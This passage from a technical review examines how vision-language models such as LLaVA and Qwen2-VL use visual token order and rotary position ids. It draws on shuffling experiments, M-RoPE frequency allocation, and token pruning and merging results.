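In another experiment in the same paper, Lee and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision caption each image, generated a new image from the caption, and asked the original questions about the new image. An image generated from a short caption loses details such as the numbers in a chart and the exact shape of a curve. Yet the replacement lowered LLaVA-1.5's MathVista score by only 1.8 points, less than the shuffle did, so that score provides little evidence about the effect of token order. LLaVA-OneVision's score fell by 24.8 points,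 so its MathVista result is more informative.

MMVP is the better evidence that the models tolerate shuffled visual tokens, because their answers on it depend on the images. Replacing the images lowered the three LLaVA models' scores by 14.0 to 23.3 points. Shuffling the tokens changed no model's score by more than 1.33 points, and two of the three changes were gains. For these questions, the models can evidently get the information they need from the tokens in any order.

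Lee and colleagues also conclude from their picture test that the models are "sensitive to spatial structures". This seems to contradict the first label, but the picture test changes the image that the encoder receives. In LLaVA-OneVision the results of the two tests differ only in degree, since the token shuffle also lowered its scores on MathVista and AI2D.

### The bag-of-tokens claim

Qi and colleagues ran the full shuffle on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 independently and with different benchmarks. They found losses at least as small.

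| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 78.2 | 77.35 | 0.85 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 87.3 | 87.10 | 0.20 |
| GQA (questions about objects and relations) | 61.36 | 58.62 | 2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting and relative position) | 56.59 | 56.26 | 0.33 |

They conclude from these losses, and from the small drop in performance when all visual tokens are averaged into one, that the language model treats an image as a "bag of tokens". The phrase adapts "bag of words", a representation of a text that records which words occur but not their order. They connect this to a familiar weakness of such models, which can correctly name an apple and a cup but still misjudge which is on the left.

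The claim combines two statements that need separate evidence: that the model ignores the order of visual tokens, and that it has no information about the image's layout. The shuffle tests only the first, because each token keeps its encoder position code and a model could read the layout from that. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, where they argue that flattening an image into a one-dimensional sequence of patches discards its two-dimensional structure. Flattening removes the grid from the position ids but not from the encoder's vectors.

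On CV-Bench 2D, where many questions concern relative position, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 56.59% before its visual tokens were shuffled and lost 0.33 points afterwards. The low starting score supports the view that the model handles layout poorly. It also makes the small loss poor evidence about whether the model uses token order, because a model that often guesses before the shuffle can go on guessing after it. The largest loss was on GQA, which is at least consistent with the model making some use of order in questions about relations.

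Qi and colleagues' test with coloured shapes is harder to pass by guessing. It has 500 images, in groups of 100 with two, three, four, five and six objects. The images in each group show the same objects and differ only in where the objects are placed. Each image comes with six questions, which identify objects by colour, shape or both and ask for either an absolute position ("at the bottom") or a relative one ("below the square").

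A revised version of the paper, published at the conference COLM in 2026, reports a sharp drop on this test when the tokens are shuffled, which weakens the first statement. If LLaVA-1.5 took all its spatial information from inside the tokens, shuffling should have hurt performance as little here as on POPE. The drop suggests that the model also uses the sequence when it can't infer locations from familiar scenes. A control that used the same shuffled images but asked questions unrelated to location, such as whether a red circle is present, would make this inference firmer. If the model failed those questions too, the shuffle would have damaged its recognition of shapes, each of which may cover many patches.

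The revised version also introduces a Position Sensitivity Index, which measures how much a model relies on token order. Two other tools measure how attention heads divide attention between image and text, and how strongly the output depends on RoPE. Separate measures for order and RoPE improve on a single accuracy figure.

### Do large visual tokens drown out position?

Qi and colleagues attribute the weak use of order to the large norms (vector lengths) of visual tokens. They measured the norms of the visual and text tokens entering the language model for 5,000 captioned images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Visual token norms ranged from about 10 to 1,000, compared with about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens, whose mean was 0.83.

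Their argument starts from the attention score of a query and a key,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\phi_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where the angle $\phi_{ij}$ includes the rotation by RoPE. Since RoPE leaves the norms alone, very large visual tokens would produce very large scores and take over the softmax. To go on producing sensible text, the model would have to learn during training to scale these scores down. Visual tokens would then receive little attention, and changes in their position ids would have little effect on the output.

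The first step does not hold for the language model inside LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna derives from LLaMA, and models of that family normalise each token before they compute queries, keys and values from it. For a token $x$ with $D$ components, the normalisation is

$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}},$$

where $g$ is a learned vector of scale factors, one per component, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. A tiny constant under the root, which prevents division by zero, hardly matters for large vectors. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the numerator and denominator alike, so

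$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(cx) = \operatorname{RMSNorm}(x).$$

The model normalises each token's vector $x$ before computing $q$ and $k$, so a visual token of norm 100 and a copy scaled to norm 1 produce the same query, key and value in the first layer. The score formula uses the norms of $q$ and $k$. The measured norms of 10 to 1,000 are norms of $x$ and do not affect the first layer's scores.

Even without normalisation, the argument would have trouble explaining why position suffers more than content. Multiplying the norms enlarges the whole score, including the part that varies with the angle of rotation. Low attention to the image as a whole does not single out position either. Among the patches, the ratio between two attention weights is

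$$\frac{a_{im}}{a_{in}} = e^{\,s_{im}-s_{in}},$$

which does not depend on how much attention goes elsewhere. If a text token gives the image a tenth of its former attention, it receives a tenth as much information about the objects as well as about their places. A model in that state should be bad at naming objects, and LLaVA-1.5 is good at it.

The evidence on attention also appears to conflict. The first version of the paper relies on visual tokens receiving low attention weights, while the abstract of the revised version reports that visual tokens and the system prompt (the fixed instructions before the conversation) dominate attention. Both can be true if each of the 576 visual tokens receives little attention but the image as a whole receives a lot.

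### What the norms do change

The norm does matter after the first attention operation. Each layer adds an update to the token it processes, and the token it adds to is the original one, before normalisation. Suppose a layer computes the update $u$ from the normalised token. If the token has been scaled up by $c$, the result is

$$cx + u = c\left(x + \frac{u}{c}\right).$$

The next layer normalises again, which removes the factor $c$ in front and leaves $x + u/c$, where the update has shrunk. An update of length 1 at right angles to the token turns a text token of norm 0.83 by about 50 degrees, but a visual token of norm 100 by about half a degree.

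*The Unseen Bias* (2025) analyses this effect in "pre-norm" models, which normalise before each operation, as LLaMA does. It calls the result "representational inertia", meaning that visual tokens with high norms change their meaning much more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens do. The paper measured norms and speed of change in a range of mainstream multimodal models and found both differences.

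The analysis does not concern token order, but it suggests another way large norms could make a model tolerant of shuffling. With a causal mask, order affects what information visual tokens take from the tokens before them. If visual tokens barely change, they take little from one another, so their order has little effect on them. In the extreme case, where $c$ is so large that they don't change at all, every text token attends to the same visual vectors whatever their order, and an order-only edit would have no effect. A full shuffle could still affect the answer, but only by changing the patches' position ids and therefore their distances from the words.

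This mechanism would weaken the effect of the mask more than that of RoPE, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues propose. It may matter most in the early layers. When Lee and colleagues added noise to either the image or the text tokens at different depths, the image tokens mattered more only in roughly the first eight layers. If visual tokens exchange little information in those layers, most of what they exchange later may come too late to affect the answer. This is an inference from two separate papers, and real models fall well short of the extreme case.

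To address this, Qi and colleagues normalised the vision encoder's output so that its norms matched those of text. They also took features from the encoder's layers 12, 16, 20 and 24, because intermediate layers may retain more local detail than the last ones. These changes improved accuracy on the coloured shapes, most clearly when an image contained many objects, and also improved results on standard benchmarks.

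*The Unseen Bias* tested a closely related change in LLaVA-1.5, adding a single normalisation layer with carefully chosen starting values after the connector. It reports higher scores on a wide set of multimodal benchmarks and on text-only tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Visual positions cannot easily explain the MMLU gain, since those questions contain no images. Training with better-matched tokens presumably improved the language model itself. A higher spatial score after normalisation may have the same general cause, so it does not show that large norms had been obscuring positional information.

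The revised version of Qi and colleagues' paper has more direct evidence, because it reports that targeted interventions restore sensitivity to position in the way their account predicts. However, we would expect much the same result if the visual tokens were updating slowly. The two accounts predict different results when position ids and token order are edited separately. If large norms suppress RoPE, normalising them should mainly strengthen the effect of changing position ids, whereas if they slow the exchange between visual tokens, it should also strengthen the effect of changing only the order.

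### Questions that do not need the layout

A simpler reason for small losses is that most of the questions can be answered without knowing where anything is. In POPE, the model has to say whether an object is in the picture, so it can answer "yes" for a dog from one recognisable patch, wherever that patch is in the sequence.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) went further than shuffling and randomly deleted image tokens before they entered the language model, testing LLaVA-1.5, three sizes of Qwen3-VL, and Gemma-3-12B. Removing a substantial fraction of the tokens lowered performance only slightly on a widely used hallucination benchmark. If many tokens can be removed without much harm, their order can hardly be critical for the same questions. Any reasonable model would then show a loss like the 0.2 points on POPE in the shuffle experiment, whether or not it uses order on other tasks.

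A model can often guess the answer even to questions about position. *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (2023), which studied an earlier generation of models, measured how well a classifier could tell the relative position of two objects from a model's internal vectors. Accuracy was above 88% with position information in the input and 80.0% without it, so the information added only about eight points. The paper attributes this to the strong tendency of objects to appear in their usual places, such as shoes near the bottom of a photograph and clouds near the top.

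The explanation fits the results on photographs well. It also accounts for the difference between standard benchmarks and the coloured shapes, where a circle is as likely to be above a square as below it. The wider pattern is similar: *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) finds models brittle on two-dimensional relations despite strong scores on general benchmarks. However, the explanation does not cover every result. Models can still answer some layout questions after token order is removed, because the layout is available from another source.

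### Position information inside the tokens

A language model can use the encoder position code without any help from the sequence. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an informal proof of how this can work. Write the visual token from patch $p$ as a part $s_p$ for its content and a part that encodes its place, $B\,\psi(p)$, where $\psi(p)$ holds the place and the matrix $B$ converts it into the model's own vectors. When the word "cup" in the question attends to the image with weights $\alpha_p$, it receives, leaving out normalisation and small deviations,

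$$\sum_p \alpha_p W_V x_p = \sum_p \alpha_p W_V s_p \;+\; W_V B \sum_p \alpha_p\,\psi(p).$$

The second term is an average of the places the word attends to. Suppose the cup occupies columns 3 and 4 of the grid and the plate columns 18 and 19, and each word attends evenly to its own object. If one component of $\psi$ is the column number, "cup" receives 3.5 and "plate" receives 18.5. A later layer can then answer "left" just by comparing the two numbers.

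If $\psi(p)$ comes from the encoder and the weights $\alpha_p$ depend on the content of the patches, a shuffle changes only the order in which the model adds the terms. The proof also allows $\psi$ to come from RoPE, and a shuffle would change the RoPE contribution. The same paper reports that the models' position encodings explain the location information in object words through a linear relation of this kind.

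In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that the dominant spatial signal originates in the vision encoder and is spread over all visual tokens, including those of the background. The intermediate layers of the language model also contain spatial relations, but these have only a secondary influence on predictions. Because the encoder's signal is spread so widely, it should be hard to destroy by moving tokens around or deleting some of them. This would also help explain why a single averaged token retains as much as it does.

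Token order can still bias a language model that doesn't take the layout from it. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) placed the same small image at different positions on a white background and compared the encoder's features with those of a caption. In all five models tested, the similarity stayed stable wherever the image was. The results of several complete models still varied with the position of the relevant image, and LLaVA-v1.6 (another name for LLaVA-NeXT) varied more than Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3. The paper's hypothesis is that causal attention makes a token's contribution depend on its place in the sequence.

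Shuffling may hide such a bias. In raster order, all the tokens of an object near the top of an image come early in the sequence. Shuffling scatters them, so some land in favoured positions and others in neglected ones. This helps objects that were in neglected positions but hurts those that were in favoured ones, so the average benchmark score may change little. A language model could therefore treat early and late tokens quite differently and still show only a small loss when the tokens are shuffled.

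### Why charts are different

LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision had by far their largest losses on ChartQA. Neither of the last two explanations predicts this on its own, because the encoder's position code was as intact for the charts as for the photographs.

Training is one possible explanation. According to Lee and colleagues, the 158,000 examples of visual instruction data for LLaVA-1.5 included no charts or diagrams. LLaVA-NeXT had 760,000 examples and LLaVA-OneVision 3.1 million, both with text-rich images. Numbers in charts often span several patches, and a language model has been trained more on digits in the right order than on anything it must reassemble from position codes. Training on many charts may therefore teach a model to use raster order for text inside images, which it would not otherwise learn to do.

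The three models are too few and too different to establish this. LLaVA-1.5 was already so poor at charts that shuffling could hardly make it worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the number of visual tokens matters, pointing to the 729 in LLaVA-OneVision. But LLaVA-NeXT can produce up to 2,880 and lost less on average, so the count alone predicts the loss poorly.

The way LLaVA-NeXT divides an image may matter more than the number of tokens it produces. It encodes a large image once as a whole and once for each of up to four tiles, producing 576 tokens each time. Every pass through the encoder uses the same position codes, so the top-left patches of all tiles carry the same code, which doesn't show which tile a token came from. Token order normally supplies that information, but shuffling the whole sequence removes it. The model must then infer where a detail belongs from its content or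 from the encoding of the whole image.

This would explain why LLaVA-NeXT kept its scores on most photographs, for which the overview is often enough, but lost so much on charts with small print. The explanation applies less clearly to LLaVA-OneVision, which can also use tiles, because 729 tokens correspond to a single view. If Lee and colleagues ran it with one view per image, something else must have caused its losses.

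Prompts with several separate images pose a similar problem, since each image again comes with the same encoder position code. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-Image Vision-Language Models* found that predictions changed significantly when whole images changed places. It also found that open-source models did best with images late in the sequence and worse with those in the middle or at the beginning. Image order therefore affects these models' predictions, even where the order of patches within one image may not.

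Ablations of LLaVA-OneVision's position ids and mirror tests of InternVL3 can separate the language model's contribution from the encoder's. Shuffling LLaVA-NeXT's tokens only within their own tile would be enough to test whether the tiles cause the low chart scores. The sequence would still indicate which tile each token belongs to, and the encoder's position code would indicate where in the tile. If chart scores recovered, that would point to the tiles as the cause. If they stayed low, the more likely cause would be that the model reads the text inside a chart in raster order.

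## Multimodal rotary positions in Qwen2-VL and its successors

In a LLaVA-style model, a visual token's position id depends on its place in the sequence. *Qwen2-VL*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced M-RoPE in 2024 to base the ids on each patch's location in the image instead, and Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL use later versions of it. As long as each token keeps its patch's ids, token order does not distort the distances between patches, but it can still affect the answer through the causal mask.

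### Three ids for each token

Each token $i$ has a time, a height and a width id, $\mathbf{p}_i = (t_i, h_i, w_i)$. Pair $\ell$ of a query's or key's components rotates at speed $\theta_\ell$, as in ordinary RoPE, but M-RoPE assigns every pair to one axis, $a(\ell)$, and only the id on that axis turns the pair. If $\rho(\varphi)$ is a rotation by the angle $\varphi$, the score of query $i$ and key $j$ before scaling is

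$$s_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} q_{i,\ell}^\top\, \rho\!\big(\theta_\ell\,[\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i]_{a(\ell)}\big)\, k_{j,\ell}.$$

The score still depends only on differences between ids, but there are now three of them, in time, height and width. A text token's three ids are equal, which reduces the formula to ordinary RoPE. The tokens of one image share a time id, and their height and width ids count rows and columns. Text after the image starts at the largest id so far plus one.

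Suppose a prompt has four text tokens, then an image with the tokens A, B, C in its top row and D, E, F below them, then more text.

| Token | One-dimensional id | V2PE id, step 1/16 | M-RoPE ids (time, height, width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text tokens | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 3) |
| A | 4 | 3.0625 | (4, 4, 4) |
| B | 5 | 3.125 | (4, 4, 5) |
| C | 6 | 3.1875 | (4, 4, 6) |
| D | 7 | 3.25 | (4, 5, 4) |
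| E | 8 | 3.3125 | (4, 5, 5) |
| F | 9 | 3.375 | (4, 5, 6) |
| Next text token | 10 | 4.375 | (7, 7, 7) |

If a row of image patches A, B and C sits directly above a row that starts with D, one-dimensional ids place D three positions from A but only one from C. M-RoPE ids follow the patches' layout in the image, so D differs from A by one step in height, and from C by one step in height and two in width.

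V2PE, in the third column, still places all tokens in a single sequence but uses smaller position steps for visual tokens. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its step sizes as 1, 1/2 and so on down to 1/256, and *OMEGA* (2025) tests it with 1/16 and 1/256. At 1/16, the 576 tokens of a LLaVA-1.5 image would take up 36 positions. The smaller steps help with long inputs but don't undo the flattening, since D is still three times as far from A as from C.

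M-RoPE also reduces the positional distance between image and text tokens. A 24 by 24 grid of tokens spans 24 positions on each spatial axis, whereas one-dimensional ids need 576. Only the grid's longer side determines how far the following text is shifted, so a strip of 1 by 24 tokens shifts it as far as the full square does. Li (2026), in *RIG-RoPE*, criticises this rule for making progress through the context depend on the shape of a local grid.

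According to SemanticDiff's *Fix Qwen2.5-VL temporal RoPE scaling applied to still images*, the widely used Transformers library at one point departed from this scheme by multiplying the starting time id of still images by a factor meant for video. With a factor of 2, the image in the example would get the time id 8 instead of 4. This would make its patches' offsets from the text wrong while leaving their offsets from one another correct. Results on how Qwen2.5-VL relates words to image positions may therefore depend on the library version.

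### What reordering does under M-RoPE

If a designer fed the same image column by column, as A, D, B, E, C, F, D's one-dimensional id would change from 7 to 5, but its M-RoPE id would stay (4, 5, 4), provided that the software assigns ids by grid position.

A full shuffle breaks that link. If A and F trade places, F gets (4, 4, 4), the coordinates of the top-left corner, although the vision encoder processed it as the bottom-right patch. These coordinates contradict any location information in the token itself. A drop in accuracy could come from this conflict or from the changed mask.

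An order-only edit swaps A and F, so the sequence becomes F, B, C, D, E, A, but A keeps position (4, 4, 4) and F keeps (4, 5, 6). Every query and key keeps its rotation, so each pair's first-layer score is unchanged. The edit changes only which tokens can attend to which. Among the visual tokens, F could attend to all six and can now attend only to itself, while A can now attend to all six. B can attend to F instead of A. The edit affects the text tokens only from the second layer on.

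M-RoPE therefore reduces the dependence on token order without removing it. The position ids can move with their tokens when the order changes, which meets one condition for exact invariance, but the causal mask still depends on order and violates the other. Shapourian and colleagues gave ZAYA1-VL a two-way mask but kept one-dimensional ids, because they found that multimodal RoPE needed more compute and data than they had available to give consistent gains. Order-only and mirror tests on Qwen models measure how much the remaining dependence matters in practice.

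It also makes attention maps harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that attention in M-RoPE models concentrates on the top-left corner of each image or video frame. They compare this to language models' heavy attention to the first tokens of a text, and propose "spatial-reset", which restarts the height and width ids for each image so that the corner has the small ids that tend to receive more attention in language models. But the top-left patch of a still image is also first in the sequence, and the only one that every other patch can attend to. An order-only edit could separate the two explanations. In the example, attention would stay on A if it followed the ids and move to F if it followed the sequence.

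### Dividing up the frequencies

The effect of a false coordinate depends on how fast the pairs on its axis rotate. Each attention head in Qwen2-VL has 128 components, or 64 pairs. According to *HoPE* (2025), time gets 32 components and each spatial axis gets 48, which makes 16, 24 and 24 pairs. *PPE* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, the axes take consecutive blocks, with the fastest pairs for time, the middle ones for height and the slowest for width. Some papers call the middle block horizontal, but the code assigns it to height.

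Huang, Liu and colleagues, some of whom are on the Qwen team, trained their models with a rotary base of 1,000,000, which gives rotation speeds of $\theta_\ell = 10^{-6\ell/64}$ for $\ell = 0, \dots, 63$.

| Axis | Pairs | Fastest, radians per position | Slowest, radians per position | Fastest pair's turn over 23 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–15 | 1 | 0.039 | none within an image |
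| Height | 16–39 | 0.032 | 0.00022 | 42 degrees |
| Width | 40–63 | 0.000178 | 0.0000012 | 0.23 degrees |

The last column covers an image of 24 by 24 visual tokens. The pairs that would best separate neighbouring patches are assigned to time, so they do not rotate between patches of the same image. The top and bottom edges differ by a clear angle, but the left and right edges differ by at most 0.0041 radians, which changes a pair's contribution to the score by no more than 0.4% of the product of the query's and key's lengths in that pair. A model could compensate only with very long vectors in the width pairs, so in practice the original M-RoPE hardly encodes width.

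Yet the Qwen team trained Qwen2-VL to locate objects by writing the corners of a box as horizontal and vertical coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The model must therefore get much of its horizontal information from the causal mask or the vision encoder. The encoder applies a two-dimensional RoPE inside its own attention, with separate rotations for rows and columns, instead of using learned position vectors.

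The figures also suggest a test on Qwen2-VL, in which shuffling position ids along each row should have almost no effect, but shuffling them along each column should noticeably hurt performance. Fully shuffling the tokens themselves would be less selective, because it also changes which tokens each one can attend to under the mask.

Huang, Liu and colleagues tried speeding up the rotation of the spatial axes by giving them a smaller base, but most benchmark scores were poor. They attribute this to a mismatch with the RoPE that the language model had learned from text. Interleaving keeps the 64 rotation speeds unchanged and assigns them in turn to time, height, width, time and so on. Qwen3-VL does this with 24 dimension pairs for time and 20 for each spatial axis, according to AWS documentation. In vLLM's code, width gets pairs 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 59, and time also gets the four slowest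 pairs.

With the same base of 1,000,000, the fastest width pair in Qwen3-VL's scheme would turn by 0.65 radians per column, about 3,650 times as fast as in the original scheme. Eight width pairs would turn by at least 0.1 radians across 24 columns, compared with none in the original. False width ids should therefore disturb Qwen3-VL far more than Qwen2-VL, and a shuffling result for one model may not hold for the other.

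*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) justifies interleaving mainly by long videos rather than better image layout. Long videos had suffered because the time axis had only fast pairs. The report also replaces Qwen2.5-VL's time ids, which were tied to clock time and became very large in long videos, with timestamps written as text. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) applies the same interleaving to finding buttons and icons on a screen, where fast pairs help with precise location. VideoRoPE and HoPE instead give time the slowest pairs, which leaves the spatial axes with mostly fast ones. MHRoPE, a second proposal by Huang, Liu and colleagues, assigns whole attention heads to each axis.

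### Text has no place in the picture

M-RoPE gives text tokens height and width ids, although words have no position in the image. In the example, the first word after the image has ids (7, 7, 7). It is three steps from A on every axis, but only two steps from F in height and one in width. Two patches with identical content can therefore get different attention scores from the same word. This might help the model connect words with regions, or it might be an arbitrary preference for some parts of the image.

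Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, prove that no single set of coordinates can remove this preference and keep the geometry of the image. Write $R_{ij}$ for the whole set of rotations that the offset from token $i$ to token $j$ produces. For a word $x$ and two patches $a$ and $b$ of the same image,

$$R_{ab} = R_{xa}^\top R_{xb}.$$

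The word is neutral towards location if both patches have the same rotation relative to it. The right-hand side is then a rotation multiplied by its own inverse, so $R_{ab}$ is the identity, and the ids do not distinguish a patch $b$ next to $a$ from one on the other side of the picture. Conversely, if $R_{ab}$ is the identity, both patches have the same rotation relative to the word. Both results hold for any choice of coordinates and any allocation of frequencies.

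Circle-RoPE is designed to achieve neutrality within a single layout by placing the patches on a ring around the line of text positions, so that all of them are equally far from any given word. But RoPE encodes each axis separately and doesn't measure this distance. For example, two patches displaced from the text line by (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) are equally far from every word, but their time ids differ by 1, so their time pairs have different rotations. Liu and colleagues show that neutrality would require the two patches' rotations to differ by a whole number of turns in every pair. The ring also distorts the distances between patches, and Huang, Liu and colleagues point out that it puts all the frames of a video in the same place. Circle-RoPE doesn't change the causal mask, so token order can still matter.

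Several images in one prompt raise a related problem. If two words follow the image in the example and then a second image begins, its top-left patch gets (9, 9, 9), five steps below and to the right of the first image's corner. More words in between would increase this apparent offset. Li argues that such offsets have no intrinsic meaning, because each image has its own arbitrary origin. RIG-RoPE ignores height and width between unrelated images and between images and text. In a test on Qwen2-VL-2B, moving the second image's coordinates changed the original model's output but left the RIG-RoPE version's exactly the same. Any practical benefit is unproven. On a task with 72 test items, RIG-RoPE got two more right in one of three training runs and the same number in the other two.

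### Removing one kind of position at a time

Liu and colleagues got around their own proof by giving every patch two sets of coordinates. The true set records the patch's row and column. The neutral set is the same for every patch in the image, (4, 4, 4) for all six patches in the example. The model can use either set for attention between text and patches and either set for attention among patches, which makes four possible settings.

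They first changed the coordinates in the released Qwen3-VL models without retraining. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Grounding means drawing a box around a described object. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.5, or 0.9 on the strict measure.

| Location in the ids for | 10 general benchmarks | 4 spatial benchmarks | Grounding, 0.5 | Grounding, 0.9 |
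|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text–patch and patch–patch attention | 75.9 | 49.4 | 87.1 | 56.0 |
| Patch–patch only | 76.0 | 49.7 | 87.0 | 55.7 |
| Text–patch only | 68.9 | 47.0 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 68.6 | 47.2 | 16.4 | 0.7 |

Qwen3-VL evidently makes little use of the position offsets between words and patches. The offsets among patches matter a great deal for grounding, which collapsed in the same way in the 2B and 8B models when all of an image's patches had the same position ids. But neither model was trained on such images, so the collapse doesn't prove that the model needs these ids to locate things.

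Training new models in each setting is a better test. Liu and colleagues combined Qwen3-VL's vision encoder with a text-only Qwen3 model and a new connector, and trained all four versions on the same data. They trained each version three times with interleaved M-RoPE and averaged the results, then once with IL-RoPE, which sets the height and width ids of text to zero. The results below are again for the 4B size.

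| Location in the ids for | Interleaved: spatial | Interleaved: 0.5 | Interleaved: 0.9 | IL-RoPE: spatial | IL-RoPE: 0.5 | IL-RoPE: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text–patch and patch–patch attention | 38.0 | 86.4 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 85.9 | 26.5 |
| Patch–patch only | 39.3 | 86.5 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 86.0 | 28.0 |
| Text–patch only | 38.8 | 85.9 | 23.9 | 38.4 | 85.7 | 23.9 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 86.2 | 26.2 | 38.1 | 85.9 | 23.4 |

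The collapse disappears in a model that never had row and column ids, which finds the right region about as often as one that did. It must get the location from the vision encoder or the token order, the only sources left. The patch ids still help with the exact edges of a box. When they were neutral, strict scores fell by 4.1 points with interleaved M-RoPE and by 2.6 with IL-RoPE, though by only 0.7 in the 2B model. The four spatial benchmarks show no such benefit, and their averages rose slightly with neutral ids at the 4B size.

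Removing location from text–patch attention raised the spatial average by 1.3 points with interleaved M-RoPE and 2.1 with IL-RoPE, and raised the strict grounding score by 1.2 and 1.5 points respectively. With VideoRoPE and HoPE, the strict score rose by between 1.4 and 9.1 points. The gains are more credible because they recur across schemes, although only the interleaved M-RoPE results come from more than one run. In one comparison, where patch–patch location had already been removed, also removing text–patch location helped the interleaved M-RoPE model but lowered the IL-RoPE model's score by half a point.

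The training was also small by commercial standards, with roughly 1.3 million examples plus some grounding data. The released 4B model scores 56.0 on strict grounding, twice the score of the best-known setting here, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for training at commercial scale. For now, the evidence favours using grid positions among patches but not between patches and words.

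When the ids contain no location, even a full shuffle leaves each token's ids unchanged, so only the mask can make the order matter. With a two-way mask over the image, such a model would be exactly invariant to the shuffle.

Chen and colleagues separate the two kinds of attention for a different reason. As a reply grows longer, its newer words are farther from the image, and attention to the image fades. Their method, DIPE, lets every word in a stretch of text attend to the image as though the word were at the start of that stretch, so the distance to the image stays constant as the text grows. In long contexts, accuracy was 4.10 points higher on average than with M-RoPE. Each patch keeps its own coordinates when words attend to it, so attention from text still depends on the patch's location.

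### When tokens disappear

Long visual inputs take a lot of compute, so many systems delete some visual tokens or merge similar ones. Designers must then decide which position ids the remaining tokens get. If only E and F remain from the example, they can keep (4, 5, 5) and (4, 5, 6), which preserve their original positions but leave gaps. In a one-dimensional scheme, the software could renumber them 4 and 5, which are consecutive, as in ordinary input, but place them at the start of the image. With M-RoPE, there is no obvious rule for renumbering, because the remaining tokens need not form a rectangle.

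*Where and How to Prune* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen models that operate phones and websites from screenshots. It reports that most pruning methods keep the original position ids, but that pruning can still impair a model's sense of layout. In one example, a Qwen model correctly placed a rectangle on the right of an image. When the researchers removed all background tokens but kept the rectangle's tokens and their ids, the model answered "upper left corner".

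They explain this by the relative nature of RoPE. The rectangle's tokens keep the right offsets from one another, so the shape survives, but nothing is left to mark the edges of the picture. This explanation is incomplete, since the text could mark them. The word before the image has the ids (3, 3, 3), and its offset from F is (1, 2, 3) whether or not the other patches exist. That may not help, though, because released Qwen3-VL models hardly use the offsets between text and patches, according to the results of Liu and colleagues. Pruning also changes which tokens the mask lets a patch attend to, because the first surviving token now has no visual tokens before it, just like a top-left patch. One example isn't enough to decide between these accounts.

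Li and colleagues conclude that the surviving tokens should be spread evenly, citing how well random deletion works. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed 49.87% of steps correctly on the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web after half the visual tokens from past screenshots were deleted at random. Five purpose-built pruning methods scored between 48.90% and 49.80%, and the unpruned model scored 50.55%. These differences are small, the current screenshot was left intact, and pruning happened only at the fourth layer, after the tokens had exchanged information. The results are consistent with the idea that evenly spread tokens serve as anchors, but they do not test it closely.

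Merging is harder, because a merged token stands for several places. The clustering method Chat-UniVi gives it a position id that Huang, Jiang and colleagues describe as essentially random, while PACT uses the id of the cluster's centre. Their method, PPE, gives it several ids by dividing the rotary pairs among up to eight of the original tokens. Each original token's id is used for two time pairs, three height pairs and three width pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Chat-UniVi's merging, which removed 55% of the tokens, and compared giving each merged token one id with giving it several.

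| Benchmark | All tokens | Merged, Chat-UniVi's ids | Merged, PPE's ids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English (general questions) | 85.89 | 84.92 | 84.73 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 79.50 | 57.66 | 77.14 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 89.44 | 52.48 | 76.79 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 79.96 | 49.60 | 74.52 |

PPE changes only the position ids, so this comparison comes close to isolating their effect. As with shuffled tokens in the LLaVA family, performance drops only slightly on general questions but sharply on charts. Here the ids must account for most of the difference, which the full shuffle could not establish.

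It is less clear whether a merged token needs eight ids. In Qwen2.5-VL's block allocation, the eighth original token gets the slowest height pairs, which turn by less than half a degree over 23 rows, so its position has almost no effect. The average score on six video benchmarks was 56.74 with Chat-UniVi's ids, 57.60 with a single correct id (calculated from the six published scores, although the paper prints 57.97), and 58.69 with eight ids. Nearly half of the gain on video thus came from having one correct id.

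Wrong ids also appear to do more harm than uninformative ones. The 4B model that Liu and colleagues trained without any location in its ids lost only 1.8 points on DocVQA, from 75.5 to 73.7, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 37 points when its tokens were merged and given essentially random ids, even after fine-tuning. Part of that loss comes from the merging itself, since PPE's version lost 12.7 points. The two models were also trained differently. Still, where a system can't work out a merged token's true position, giving all visual tokens the same id from the start of training may be safer than giving them arbitrary ones.

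## Whether position comes from the vision encoder or the language model

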